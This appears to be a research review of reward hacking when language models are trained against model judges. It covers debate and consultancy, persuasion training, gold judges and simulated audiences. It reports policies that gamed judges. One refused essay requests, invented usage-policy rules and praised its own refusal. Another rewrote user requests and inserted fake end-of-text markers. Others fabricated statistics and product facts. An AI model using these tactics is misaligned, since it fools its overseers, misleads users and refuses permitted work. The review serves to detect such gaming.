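
### Training debaters and consultants

The next step was to train on the judge's verdicts, which *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* did on the same kind of reading task. The paper criticises the judge that Khan and colleagues used as too agreeable. That judge sided with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, which by the formula above would cap its accuracy at 60%. The researchers therefore fine-tuned their own judge on human verdicts to make it better calibrated and less inclined to agree.

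Researchers trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. At each turn, the model wrote two versions of its speech, and the researchers played out the rest of the debate from each. The reward was the judge's final confidence in the model's side. The trained debater beat its starting version 82.5% of the time, and the judge's accuracy on debates rose by four points over 433 questions. The consultant's win rate rose from 36% to about 50%, but the judge's accuracy did not change.

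That flat accuracy can hide a consultant that has become much better at persuading the judge of false answers. The judge's accuracy in consultancy averaged 68% over training. If it was also about 68% at both the start and the end, the formula implies that the consultant's success rate rose from 54% to 68% with correct answers and from 18% to 32% with wrong ones. The two changes cancel in the accuracy figure, so here too an investigator needs separate rates for correct and wrong answers.

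The same study helps explain why debate works. Averaging the judge's verdicts on two separate consultancies, one for each answer, raised accuracy from 68% to 72%. Showing the judge both sets of speeches together raised it to 75%, although neither side had seen the other's case. Full debate reached 77%, so seven of the nine points gained came from having both cases to compare. Single-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, were as accurate as two-turn debates. The optimistic argument relies on opponents exposing each other's errors, and there is little sign of that in these debates.

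Training against an opponent changed what the models learned. The trained debater used 96% more quoted words than its starting version. The consultant used 70% fewer, though that drop was barely statistically significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. The researchers also had an untrained GPT-4o judge both kinds of model. Its win rates correlated with the training judge's at 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. Some of what the consultants learned evidently worked on the training judge but not on others.

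### Newer tests on code, logic and mathematics

In the reading task, the debaters have information the judge lacks. Developers more often have a judge that sees the whole problem but is less capable than the model being trained. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested that case in 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as proposer and critic and a much weaker Qwen model as judge. The test's 28 questions came from programming contests, formal proofs in the Lean language, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles.

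For each question, the group collected 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. It could then calculate the effect of selection at any strength without generating more text. If $N$ solutions are ranked from worst (1) to best ($N$) by the judge's score, best-of-n picks the one with rank $k$ with probability

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

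With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being chosen when n is 1, 18% when n is 10 and 33% when n is 20. For critics, the same procedure favoured the critiques that most lowered the judge's score.

When the proposer faced the judge alone, selecting for persuasiveness raised accuracy by about 20 points on the grid puzzles. On the programming problems, the proposer's win rate rose while its accuracy fell. Adding an unselected critic prevented this and also reduced hacking on the proofs. Adding a rebuttal helped further on the puzzles and programs but hurt on the proofs, where letting the proposer think longer worked better than debate.

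Selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference to the proposer's accuracy. A follow-up posted beneath the results suggests that most of the benefit of having more critiques comes from averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary ones. The test may have been too small or too easy to detect a modest effect. Best-of-n also works on one question at a time, so it can't discover a trick that works on every question, whereas the policies in DeepMind's full training runs did find such tricks.

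One published critique shows how a judge can reach the right verdict on bad evidence. A program had to calculate the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network. In the smallest case, a centre with two points, the first step reaches one of them. Each attempt to reach the other then takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average, for a total of five. The program's formula gives six. A weak critique also gave six and identified no case where the formula failed, and the judge put the chance that the program was correct at 59%. A stronger critique gave the true answer as four, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample. The case does show that the program is wrong, but the critic's figure is wrong too. The judge had to answer in one word, so it had no room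 to check that figure.

Elasky and colleagues tested how much arguments help a judge before anyone optimises them. A stronger model wrote a solution, and a critic of the same strength decided whether to agree with it. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts every solution is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.378.

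| Task | Stronger model / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
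| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |

Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight pairings, by 2.5 to 10.9 points of plain accuracy. In the other three, the difference could be due to chance. The judges below the ability threshold summarised the arguments instead of checking them, and made basic arithmetic mistakes when they did check. The threshold depends on the task, since the gpt-oss judge benefited in mathematics but not in code.

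Debate looks less helpful when the baseline is a judge that sees only the solution, without any arguments. In all three mathematics pairings, letting a consultant explain its solution lowered the judge's score by 7 to 11 points from that baseline. Debate with the gpt-oss models only brought the score back to the baseline. By this comparison, debate clearly helps in four pairings, not five.

A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are more evenly split, and that a critic free to agree isn't an opponent. Elasky and colleagues accepted the second point, but answered the first by calculating what random judges with the same acceptance rates would score. On code with the larger Qwen models, random guessing would give debate an advantage of 0.01, compared with the actual advantage of 0.14.

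### Training a model to persuade without an opponent

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained small models to change another model's mind. Their framework, *Bayesian persuasion*, comes from economics. In it, a sender influences a rational receiver by choosing how much of the truth to reveal. Before learning the truth, the sender announces its rule for sending messages, and it has to keep to that rule.

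Suppose 40% of a policy's answers are correct, and a judge accepts an answer only if it is at least 80% likely to be correct. With no further information, the judge accepts nothing. If it learns which answers are correct, it accepts 40%. Now suppose the sender commits to a check that approves all the correct answers and one in six of the wrong ones. The check approves half of all answers, because $0.4 + 0.6/6 = 0.5$, and an approved answer is 80% likely to be correct, because $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$. The judge therefore accepts half the answers, even though it knows exactly how the check works. This is ten percentage points more than it would accept under full disclosure, and the sender has said nothing false.

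In general, the sender solves

$$\max_{\tau} \; \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \tau}\left[\hat{v}(\mu)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \tau}[\mu] = \mu_0$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the receiver's initial belief, $\mu$ is its belief after a message, $\tau$ is the distribution of those later beliefs, and $\hat{v}(\mu)$ is the sender's payoff when the receiver acts on $\mu$. The constraint keeps the receiver's beliefs right on average. In the example, half the answers leave the judge's belief at 80% and half leave it at zero, so the average is the original 40%.

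The experiments dropped most of these protections. The sender received a controversial claim, for example that seatbelt laws exist mainly to raise revenue, and argued for it in free text without committing to any rule. The receiver, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, rated its support for the claim from 1 to 7, and the sender's gain was the change in that rating. Nothing in the prompts or reward checked whether the sender's statements were true, so it could lie. The receiver's prompt even described the sender as using information objectively.

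In one exchange, DeepSeek-R1 argued that society judges physical violence too harshly compared with other harms, citing precise statistics such as a 30% difference in prison sentences that it attributed to a 2017 university study. The receiver moved from neutral to agreement, and the sender would have earned the same gain if it had invented every figure. So although Cheng and You describe their framework as focused on truthful persuasion, that description fits their theory better than their experiment.

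Reinforcement learning raised a 3-billion-parameter sender's average persuasion gain over three rounds of argument from 0.21 to 0.38. DeepSeek-R1 achieved 1.27 without this training. The trained sender also did better against two receivers it had not trained on, which Cheng and You take as evidence that it had not merely learned to exploit one model. But the choice of receiver mattered far more than the training. The untrained sender gained 1.34 against a Mistral model, more than six times its gain against Llama. Persuasion gains are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how easily the receiver is persuaded.

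### Whether the skill carries over to people

Cheng and You checked their receiver by asking 45 people to read its exchanges. Depending on the round, these readers judged that the receiver's belief had moved in a reasonable direction 77% to 85% of the time. This shows how plausible the receiver's reactions look to readers, but not whether the same arguments would have persuaded them. Cheng and You also cite a 2024 study in which models' persuasiveness scores did not correlate well with human judgments.

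The human judges in Khan's experiment read arguments that a model had selected, and debate still helped them more than consultancy did. But the researchers did not show people arguments produced without that selection, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the selection added to the arguments' effect on people.

The largest study here, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), measured persuasion directly on people in three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Further training after the initial stage made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changes to the prompt made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than tailoring messages to the individual or using larger models. The methods worked by getting models to use more information in the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues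 also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive systematically made them less accurate.

This is strong evidence that the danger comes from more than quirks of model judges. A person in conversation can't verify a stream of factual claims any better than Cheng and You's receiver could. But the evidence doesn't show that a model trained to persuade other models will persuade people to the same degree. Showing that would require testing the same trained model on both audiences.

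### What to check before rewarding persuasion

A developer who wants to reward persuasion should first find out whether the judge hears the opposing case. Repeated voting is an easy way to get a clue about whether the judge's usual verdict tends to be right. When Khan and colleagues asked the same judge several times and took the majority verdict, accuracy rose by four points in debate, where the judge hears both sides, but fell slightly in consultancy, where it hears only one. Voting favors the verdict the judge gives most often, so it helps only where that verdict tends to be right. The developer should also measure the judge's accuracy when it sees the answers without any arguments, to check whether the arguments lower it.

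Both sides also need evidence that the judge can trust. When Khan and colleagues removed quotations and left only arguments, accuracy fell in both formats because lying became easier. When they removed the arguments and left only quotations, accuracy was higher than with both. They warn that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story and the judge could not tell. For the museum prompt, a comparable safeguard would be a program that checks each artifact against the collection's catalogue. Marking evidence as unverified is not enough, because Khan's model judges sometimes believed such quotations even when told to ignore them.

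Finally, the judge has to be able to use the arguments. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues instructed the judge to trace the code itself and to mark it wrong only if there was a concrete failing input, but they found that judges mostly deferred to the critic. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Part of that drop may be due to problem difficulty, since critics make mistakes on harder problems. To separate the effect of deference from that of difficulty, a developer can attach false critiques to solutions known to be correct and count how many of those solutions the judge rejects.

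## Testing where no right answer exists

An essay, a piece of advice or a list of museum artifacts has no answer key, so investigators can't compare the policy's reward with its accuracy. Instead, they usually use a *gold judge*, a stronger model that also scores the policy's outputs but never supplies the reward. Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model this way in 2022, and newer studies use large language models with written instructions. If the training judge's scores rise while the gold judge's stall or fall, the policy has probably learned to produce outputs that the training judge overrates.

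### What a gold judge can catch

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a typical procedure. Every 20 training steps, the policy answers a set of prompts unlike those in training. The training judge and a stronger "gold" judge from another model family grade each response against a rubric. The researchers track the gold judge's score, the gap between the two judges' scores, and the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but the gold judge rejects. They also track the reward on the training domain, in case a remedy looks good only because it slowed training down.

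*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a panel of three gold judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) to measure an *exploitation rate*, the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three judges reject. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger training judge, gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not climb. HealthBench, whose rubrics come from physicians, showed the same difference. Under the weak judge, the medical policy's score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain.

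A gold panel can expose a weak training judge, but its verdict also depended on whether it had the rubric. The researchers compared the medical policy trained with the stronger judge against the model it started from. The panel's models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain, and very little to things it should avoid. A gold judge that applies the training rubric therefore misses whatever the rubric leaves out.

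### How two judges can be wrong together

Split each judge's score into the true quality $q$, an error $s$ that both judges make, and an error $u$ of its own:

$$r_{\text{train}} = q + s + u_{\text{train}} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{gold}} = q + s + u_{\text{gold}}$$

The gap between the scores is $u_{\text{train}} - u_{\text{gold}}$. The shared error cancels, so the gap contains no information about it.

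*Rubric Dropout* argues that a fixed bias in either judge can neither create nor remove a divergence between the two curves. That is right for a bias that adds the same amount to every score. But the error that training exploits grows as the policy writes more of the outputs that trigger it. Suppose a policy begins with honest answers and can learn either of two tricks:

| Output | True quality | Training judge | Gold judge |
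|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Trick that fools only the training judge | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Trick that fools both judges | 0 | 9 | 9 |

If the policy learns the trick that fools only the training judge, the training score rises to 9 and the gold score falls to 3, a gap that anyone comparing them will notice. If it learns the trick that fools both judges, both scores rise to 9 with no gap between them, even though the outputs become worthless. The reward is 9 in either case, so training doesn't favor the trick that the gold judge would catch.

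Developers try to make the training judge agree more closely with the gold judge. This removes tricks that fool only the training judge and leaves the ones that fool both. Gaming may then become rarer, but the gold judge will miss a larger share of what remains.

### The Meta and Yale experiment

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, 2026) examines whether judges that reason before scoring produce better policies than judges that score immediately. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI whose reasoning is visible. It scored about 164,000 responses to ordinary user requests on a scale from 0 to 9.

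The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict those scores. The non-reasoning judges learned only the scores. The reasoning judges, of up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well, a step called *distillation*. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

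where $s$ is the gold score and $\hat{s}$ is the judge's prediction. A judge that is three points off earns 0.89. This second stage mostly reduced garbled outputs, from 5–10% of the total to under 1%.

Each judge then supplied the reward for training three small policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. A 1,200-step run took about 120 hours on 32 GPUs, and a reasoning judge required another 32 GPUs. The researchers scored the policies on 1,000 new requests, using both the training judge and the gold judge.

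Before training any policy, they had measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 responses. The measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The judges were close together, but the policies trained on them were not:

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell while the training score rose |
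| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell while the training score rose |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Fell while the training score rose |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Fell while the training score rose |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

Training with the non-reasoning judges led to ordinary reward hacking. Larger judges delayed it and allowed a higher peak, but every policy ended up hacking. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent it at any of the four weights tested.

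With the distilled reasoning judges, the gold score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then sharply. Someone who saw only these curves would conclude that reasoning judges had solved the problem.

### What the policies had learned

The researchers then read about 100 outputs from a Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The Llama model used the same strategy throughout: it refused the request, claimed that a usage policy forbade it, and praised its own refusal.

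In one case, the user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy refused, writing that platform rules did not allow it to write text. It then marked its response as finished, added a comment approving the refusal as if from someone else, and wrote out a set of rules that banned this exact request. The gold judge gave the response a 9. In its written reasoning, the judge treated the invented rules as real, called the refusal correct and reported no adversarial content.

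Liu and colleagues had seen policies try to game the judge in preliminary runs, so they had already added markers to the judge's prompt showing where the output began and ended, and an instruction to give very low marks to any output crafted to win a high score. After finding the refusals, they rewrote the prompt several times to target this pattern, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

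Under the functional rule, this is very probably manipulation, because the usage policy is false and the judge gave it as a reason for the score. Rescoring the refusal without the invented rules and the praise would settle whether it was manipulation under that rule, but would not show intent.

### Why reasoning judges led to it

Reasoning alone doesn't explain the result. Judges that reasoned but weren't first trained to imitate the gold judge produced ordinary reward hacking, even though the 4-billion-parameter version agreed with the gold judge almost as often as its distilled counterpart (85.1 against 85.9). Qwen3-4B with reasoning but no fine-tuning did little better as a judge, since the policies trained with it barely improved in the gold judge's scores.

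Liu and colleagues take this to mean that a training judge benefits from detailed supervision of its reasoning. Another explanation is that a judge that learns to reason like the gold judge also learns to make the same mistakes. A policy that exploits those mistakes in the training judge is then likely to exploit them in the gold judge too. Both explanations could be true, and distillation may well have removed many of the training judge's own errors. But the high gold scores can't be evidence of better policies when the outputs that earned them are refusals to write an essay.

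Rubrics did not substitute for reasoning. The researchers had the gold judge write a rubric for each request and gave the rubrics to the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge. This raised the judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 before fine-tuning and from 87.8 to 89.7 after fine-tuning. The policies still hacked the fine-tuned judge, even though its agreement of 89.7 was the highest in the table above.

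The length of the reasoning did matter. The researchers trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on reasoning of different lengths:

| Reasoning effort | Average length in tokens | Agreement with gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Policies trained with the low-effort judge reached high training scores sooner and hacked more severely. Gold scores were higher with medium effort and, on average, highest with high effort. Because the gold judge was itself vulnerable, this comparison shows how closely each training judge matched the gold judge, and is weaker evidence about which judge is harder to fool.

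### Leaderboards with a model as judge

The strategy also worked on a public benchmark, Arena-Hard-V2. Its requests differ from those used in training, and so does its judge, GPT-4.1, which compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The training judge had scored answers one at a time. On the 250 creative-writing requests, the Llama policy had a win rate of 89.6% against the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2% and OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4%. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, which is nearly nine times the size of the Llama policy, scored 36.4%.

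The same policy did much worse on the 500 "hard prompts", mostly technical questions, where it scored 39.1% against a stronger baseline, o3-mini. Liu and colleagues then trained another Llama policy with a judge that compares pairs of answers. Each answer's reward was the share of other answers in its group that it beat. This took about six times as long as training with single scores. The new policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to o3 on both.

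The model learned to win by rewriting the user's request to include extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own, which put the other answer at a disadvantage. The model also praised itself and inserted false end-of-text markers.

The Arena-Hard instructions for hard prompts require the judge to write its own answer before comparing the other two. This resembles the remedy that worked for Zhou in arithmetic, but it did not stop the pairwise policy. Zhou's bound applies when the judge accepts an answer only if it exactly matches its own. When a request has many good answers, a good one need not match the judge's, so the judge has to rely on its opinion.

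The leaderboard's safeguards don't deal with this problem either. It publishes style-corrected scores, but the correction only lowered the pairwise policy's creative-writing score from 99.2% to 90.8%, which left it in second place. The margins of error, about two points either way for that score, don't account for systematic mistakes by the judge.

The policies trained from the two Qwen models did not reach the same level on the benchmark, which the researchers attribute to the starting model. The gold judge and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, so this experiment alone doesn't show that the trick transfers between companies' models. It does show that a model can rank near the top of a judge-scored leaderboard with outputs that no user would want. A leaderboard's operators could test for this by entering answers they know to be worthless, including refusals backed by invented rules, and checking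 where those answers rank.

### What agreement on a test set predicts

Agreement with the gold judge poorly predicted what would happen in training. The 738 test responses were ordinary outputs from a pool of other models, while the policies could write things those models would never write. The correct score was also defined as whatever the gold judge gave, so adding invented-policy refusals to the test set would not have helped. A training judge that gave them a 9, as the gold judge did, would have scored as perfectly accurate.

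*Which Loopholes Get Found?* reports a similar failure with judges that check answers against a reference. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's normal answers and another was 93.3% accurate, but in training, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one. The more accurate judge accepted each of two kinds of worthless string on over 60% of problems, while the other judge accepted them on 13% and 37%. Testing the judges on normal answers does not reveal this weakness.

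On the other hand, Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found that a judge's initial ability does predict how badly a policy will fool it. Wang trained small policies on arithmetic problems in 12 pairings of policy and judge, and measured each judge's initial ability by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. This AUC had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the final depth of hacking, so better judges were fooled less, although with 12 pairings the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.14 to −0.94.

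These findings can be reconciled because Wang's judges ranged from mediocre to fairly good, with AUCs of 0.68 to 0.89, while the judges in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* were all accurate on normal answers. A fixed test can rule out a bad judge, but a high score on it doesn't show that a judge will withstand training. Size doesn't reliably predict this either. On Wang's scale, 0 means a judge accepts wrong answers no more often than at the start, and 1 means it accepts all of them. Three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from different families, ended at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 with the same policy.

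An accurate judge may not be useful for training, as with the medical checkers that Ji and colleagues compared. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures accuracy and usefulness separately, in part by how often a judge gives two answers in a group the same reward. If six of eight answers score 0.8 and the others score 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied.

### Why a second judge is not independent evidence

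A model trained to win one judge's approval often learns errors that other judges also accept. Zhou had a Qwen model train on its own verdicts, then tested its wrong answers on three judges that had taken no part in the training. The share accepted rose from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge, from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge, and from 57% to 77% for a larger Qwen judge. Liu and colleagues found this transfer between two OpenAI models, and Zhou's results show that it also occurs, to varying degrees, between models from different companies.

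A policy can learn a judge's doubts as well as its blind spots. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, a policy could answer a factual question or say it did not know, and a strict judge decided which answers earned a reward. Twelve of the policy's correct answers in training were capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and the judge rejected eleven of them. On new questions, the trained Llama model declined to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of them right.

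A majority vote of five judges did no better. It rejected ten or eleven of the same twelve answers, and the two policies trained on it refused to give 85% and 95% of the capitals of former states that they knew. Their overall accuracy and refusal rates looked the same as those of policies trained with equally strict but random rejections, so the loss showed up only when results were broken down by type of question. Comparing the judges with each other would not reveal this fault, which is not manipulation because the policies made no false claims to the judges.

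Strong judges can agree and still be wrong. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tests whether AI agents take planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judging whether each run was reward hacking. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. The researchers also had people label 31 runs without seeing the judges' verdicts. The judges agreed on 23 of the clear cases, but their verdict matched the human label in only 18. The researchers had chosen difficult runs, so 18 in 23 isn't an estimate of the judges' general accuracy. But an investigator who sent people only the runs where the judges disagreed would have missed all five errors.

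### Making judges harder to fool

When a known trick is blocked, a policy may find another. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* reports four runs with an added rule that rejected one known pattern of worthless answer. In all four, the policy went on to exploit a different pattern. The researchers had planted the patterns in the policy beforehand, which made alternatives easier to find than they normally would be. But Liu and colleagues saw a similar result after their prompt warned about tricks from preliminary runs: the next policies found one that got past the warnings.

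Liu and colleagues suggest that a judge needs to keep changing during development, through training on adversarial outputs, updated prompts and rubrics, and the use of several judges at once. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) partly follows this suggestion by training the judge alongside the policy. A trick should stop working once the judge learns to recognise it. On a task based on research grants from the US National Institutes of Health, the training was unstable, though it repeatedly recovered. Larger judges consistently learned better rewards, and for some tasks the judge had to be much larger than the policy. Even a judge that keeps learning can miss things. In the grant task, the policy wrote from a title alone and the judge had no actual research results to check the text against, so the policy could fool it by writing plausibly.

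Another approach is to look for gaming without asking a judge. The *self-internalization gap*, from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, uses only the policy's own probabilities. The researchers put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have it write answers, and then measure how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left[\ell_{\text{without}}(y) - \ell_{\text{with}}(y)\right]$$

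Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of the answer $y$. The value is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write as if it had been given the rubric. Within each run, the value correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. With the weak judge, whose scores kept rising until the end of training, this peak gave a usable signal of when to stop. But the researchers validated the measure against a panel of models, so it is unclear whether it would respond to a trick that fools the whole panel.

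Methods like these need test cases in which someone knows what the policy is exploiting. Wang and colleagues created such cases by planting known biases in a judge and training policies against it. They also built an automated detector that looks for the resulting gaming in the policy's training outputs. Success on these tests shows that a detector can catch the exploitation of known biases, but it may still miss problems nobody anticipated, such as the refusals based on invented policies, which were discovered only when someone read them.

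### Reading the outputs

Nothing in Liu and colleagues' scores gave the refusals away. People found them by reading, and because the policy used the strategy so consistently, a handful of outputs would have been enough. For a rarer tactic, the necessary sample follows from a simple formula. If a share $f$ of outputs contains the tactic, the chance that a random sample of $n$ includes at least one is

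$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

A sample of 60 outputs has a 95% chance of including a tactic that appears in one output in twenty. If the tactic appears in one in a hundred, the sample needs about 300 outputs for the same chance.

The sample should be random and include outputs that every judge scored highly. It also makes sense to read outputs from several points in training, particularly once scores start to climb suddenly, as the gold scores did after the first 700 to 1,000 steps. Mixing in unlabeled outputs from the untrained model helps show whether readers prefer the trained one.

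Readers can miss errors in fluent prose, though they easily notice a refusal to write an essay. Zhou cites Wen and others (2025), who found that training on human feedback teaches models to mislead human evaluators. A person reading the museum answer may enjoy its five vivid artifacts as much as the judge did, and has to look them up to discover that they do not exist.

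## Testing on simulated customers, voters and users

Some developers want a model whose messages sell products, win votes or earn a thumbs-up. They can replace the judge with a *simulated audience*, in which language models play people and pick the messages they prefer. The audience's choices determine the reward, regardless of whether the messages are true. Testers therefore measure how often the policy's messages win and, separately, how many of its messages are false or harmful. Another model, the *detector*, usually identifies the false or harmful ones.

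### How an audience trains a policy

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used simulated audiences for three tasks. The models they trained wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

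For each source text, the policy wrote two messages, reasoning privately before each. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played 20 characters who read both, wrote down their thoughts and chose one of the messages. The characters saw only the messages, so they could not check claims against the source.

El and Zou trained two policies of 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the policy learned to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning behind it. The other method, *text feedback*, also trained the policy to predict what each character had thought:

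$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(m_{\text{win}} \mid a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi_\theta(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)$$

Here $a$ is the source text, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two messages, $m_{\text{win}}$ is the preferred one with its reasoning, and $t_i$ is the comment from character $i$. Training lowers $\mathcal{L}$, which makes the policy more likely to produce the winning message and the comments. El and Zou set $\lambda$ to 1, so each comment has the same weight as the winning message. They hoped the policy would learn from the comments which parts of a pitch had worked.

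### What the policies won and what they made up

El and Zou then had the audience choose between each trained policy's messages and those of the model it started from. The trained policies won between 50.1% and 57.5% of these choices, where 50% is a tie. GPT-4o, the detector, answered up to two yes-or-no questions about each message, and the table gives the share of messages it flagged.

| What the detector flagged | Policy | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
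|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Populism (elections) | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation (elections) | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
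| Disinformation (social media) | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The largest relative change was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share flagged for disinformation rose by 188.6% with text feedback, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. One post raised the death toll of a bombing in Quetta from the article's "at least 78" to 80. Llama's flagged posts fell from about 80 to 57. In sales, one trained policy advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material.

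If the messages are treated as independent samples, Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79% is about four standard errors, and its rise to 3.97% is about three. Every other rise in the table is less than two standard errors. But 18 of the 20 changes are rises, which suggests a small general effect as well.

El and Zou compared the trained policies only with the untrained ones, so part of this effect may come from training itself, whatever the audience preferred. Fine-tuning on a randomly chosen message from each pair would show how much changes without the audience's influence.

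### The headline figures

The abstract summarises each task by setting a gain beside a harm. In two of the three tasks, the figures come from different policies.

| Task | Gain in the abstract | Policy behind the gain | Harm in the abstract | Policy behind the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 14.0% more deceptive marketing | Llama, text feedback |
| Elections | 4.9% | Llama, text feedback | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populism | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning |
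| Social media | 7.5% | Qwen, text feedback | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more unsafe encouragement | Qwen, text feedback |

The Llama policy that gained 6.3 in sales had only 5.7% more misrepresentation. The Qwen policy with 22.3% more election disinformation gained 2.4, about half the gain that the abstract pairs with that increase. The abstract of the 2026 version, which El and Zou published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), has the same figures and mismatches.

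The gains are also easy to misread. An "increase in sales" of 6.3% means that the trained policy won 56.3% of choices against its starting model. Each simulated customer saw two pitches for the same item and had to buy from one of them, so total sales could not rise. The harms are relative changes from low starting rates, so the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is 0.32 percentage points, or about three pitches in 1,024.

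Even that rise of three pitches is doubtful, because most of it comes from one low count for the untrained model. El and Zou ran the detector three times. It flagged 18, 26 and 26 pitches from the untrained Llama model, and 28, 26 and 26 from the one trained with text feedback.

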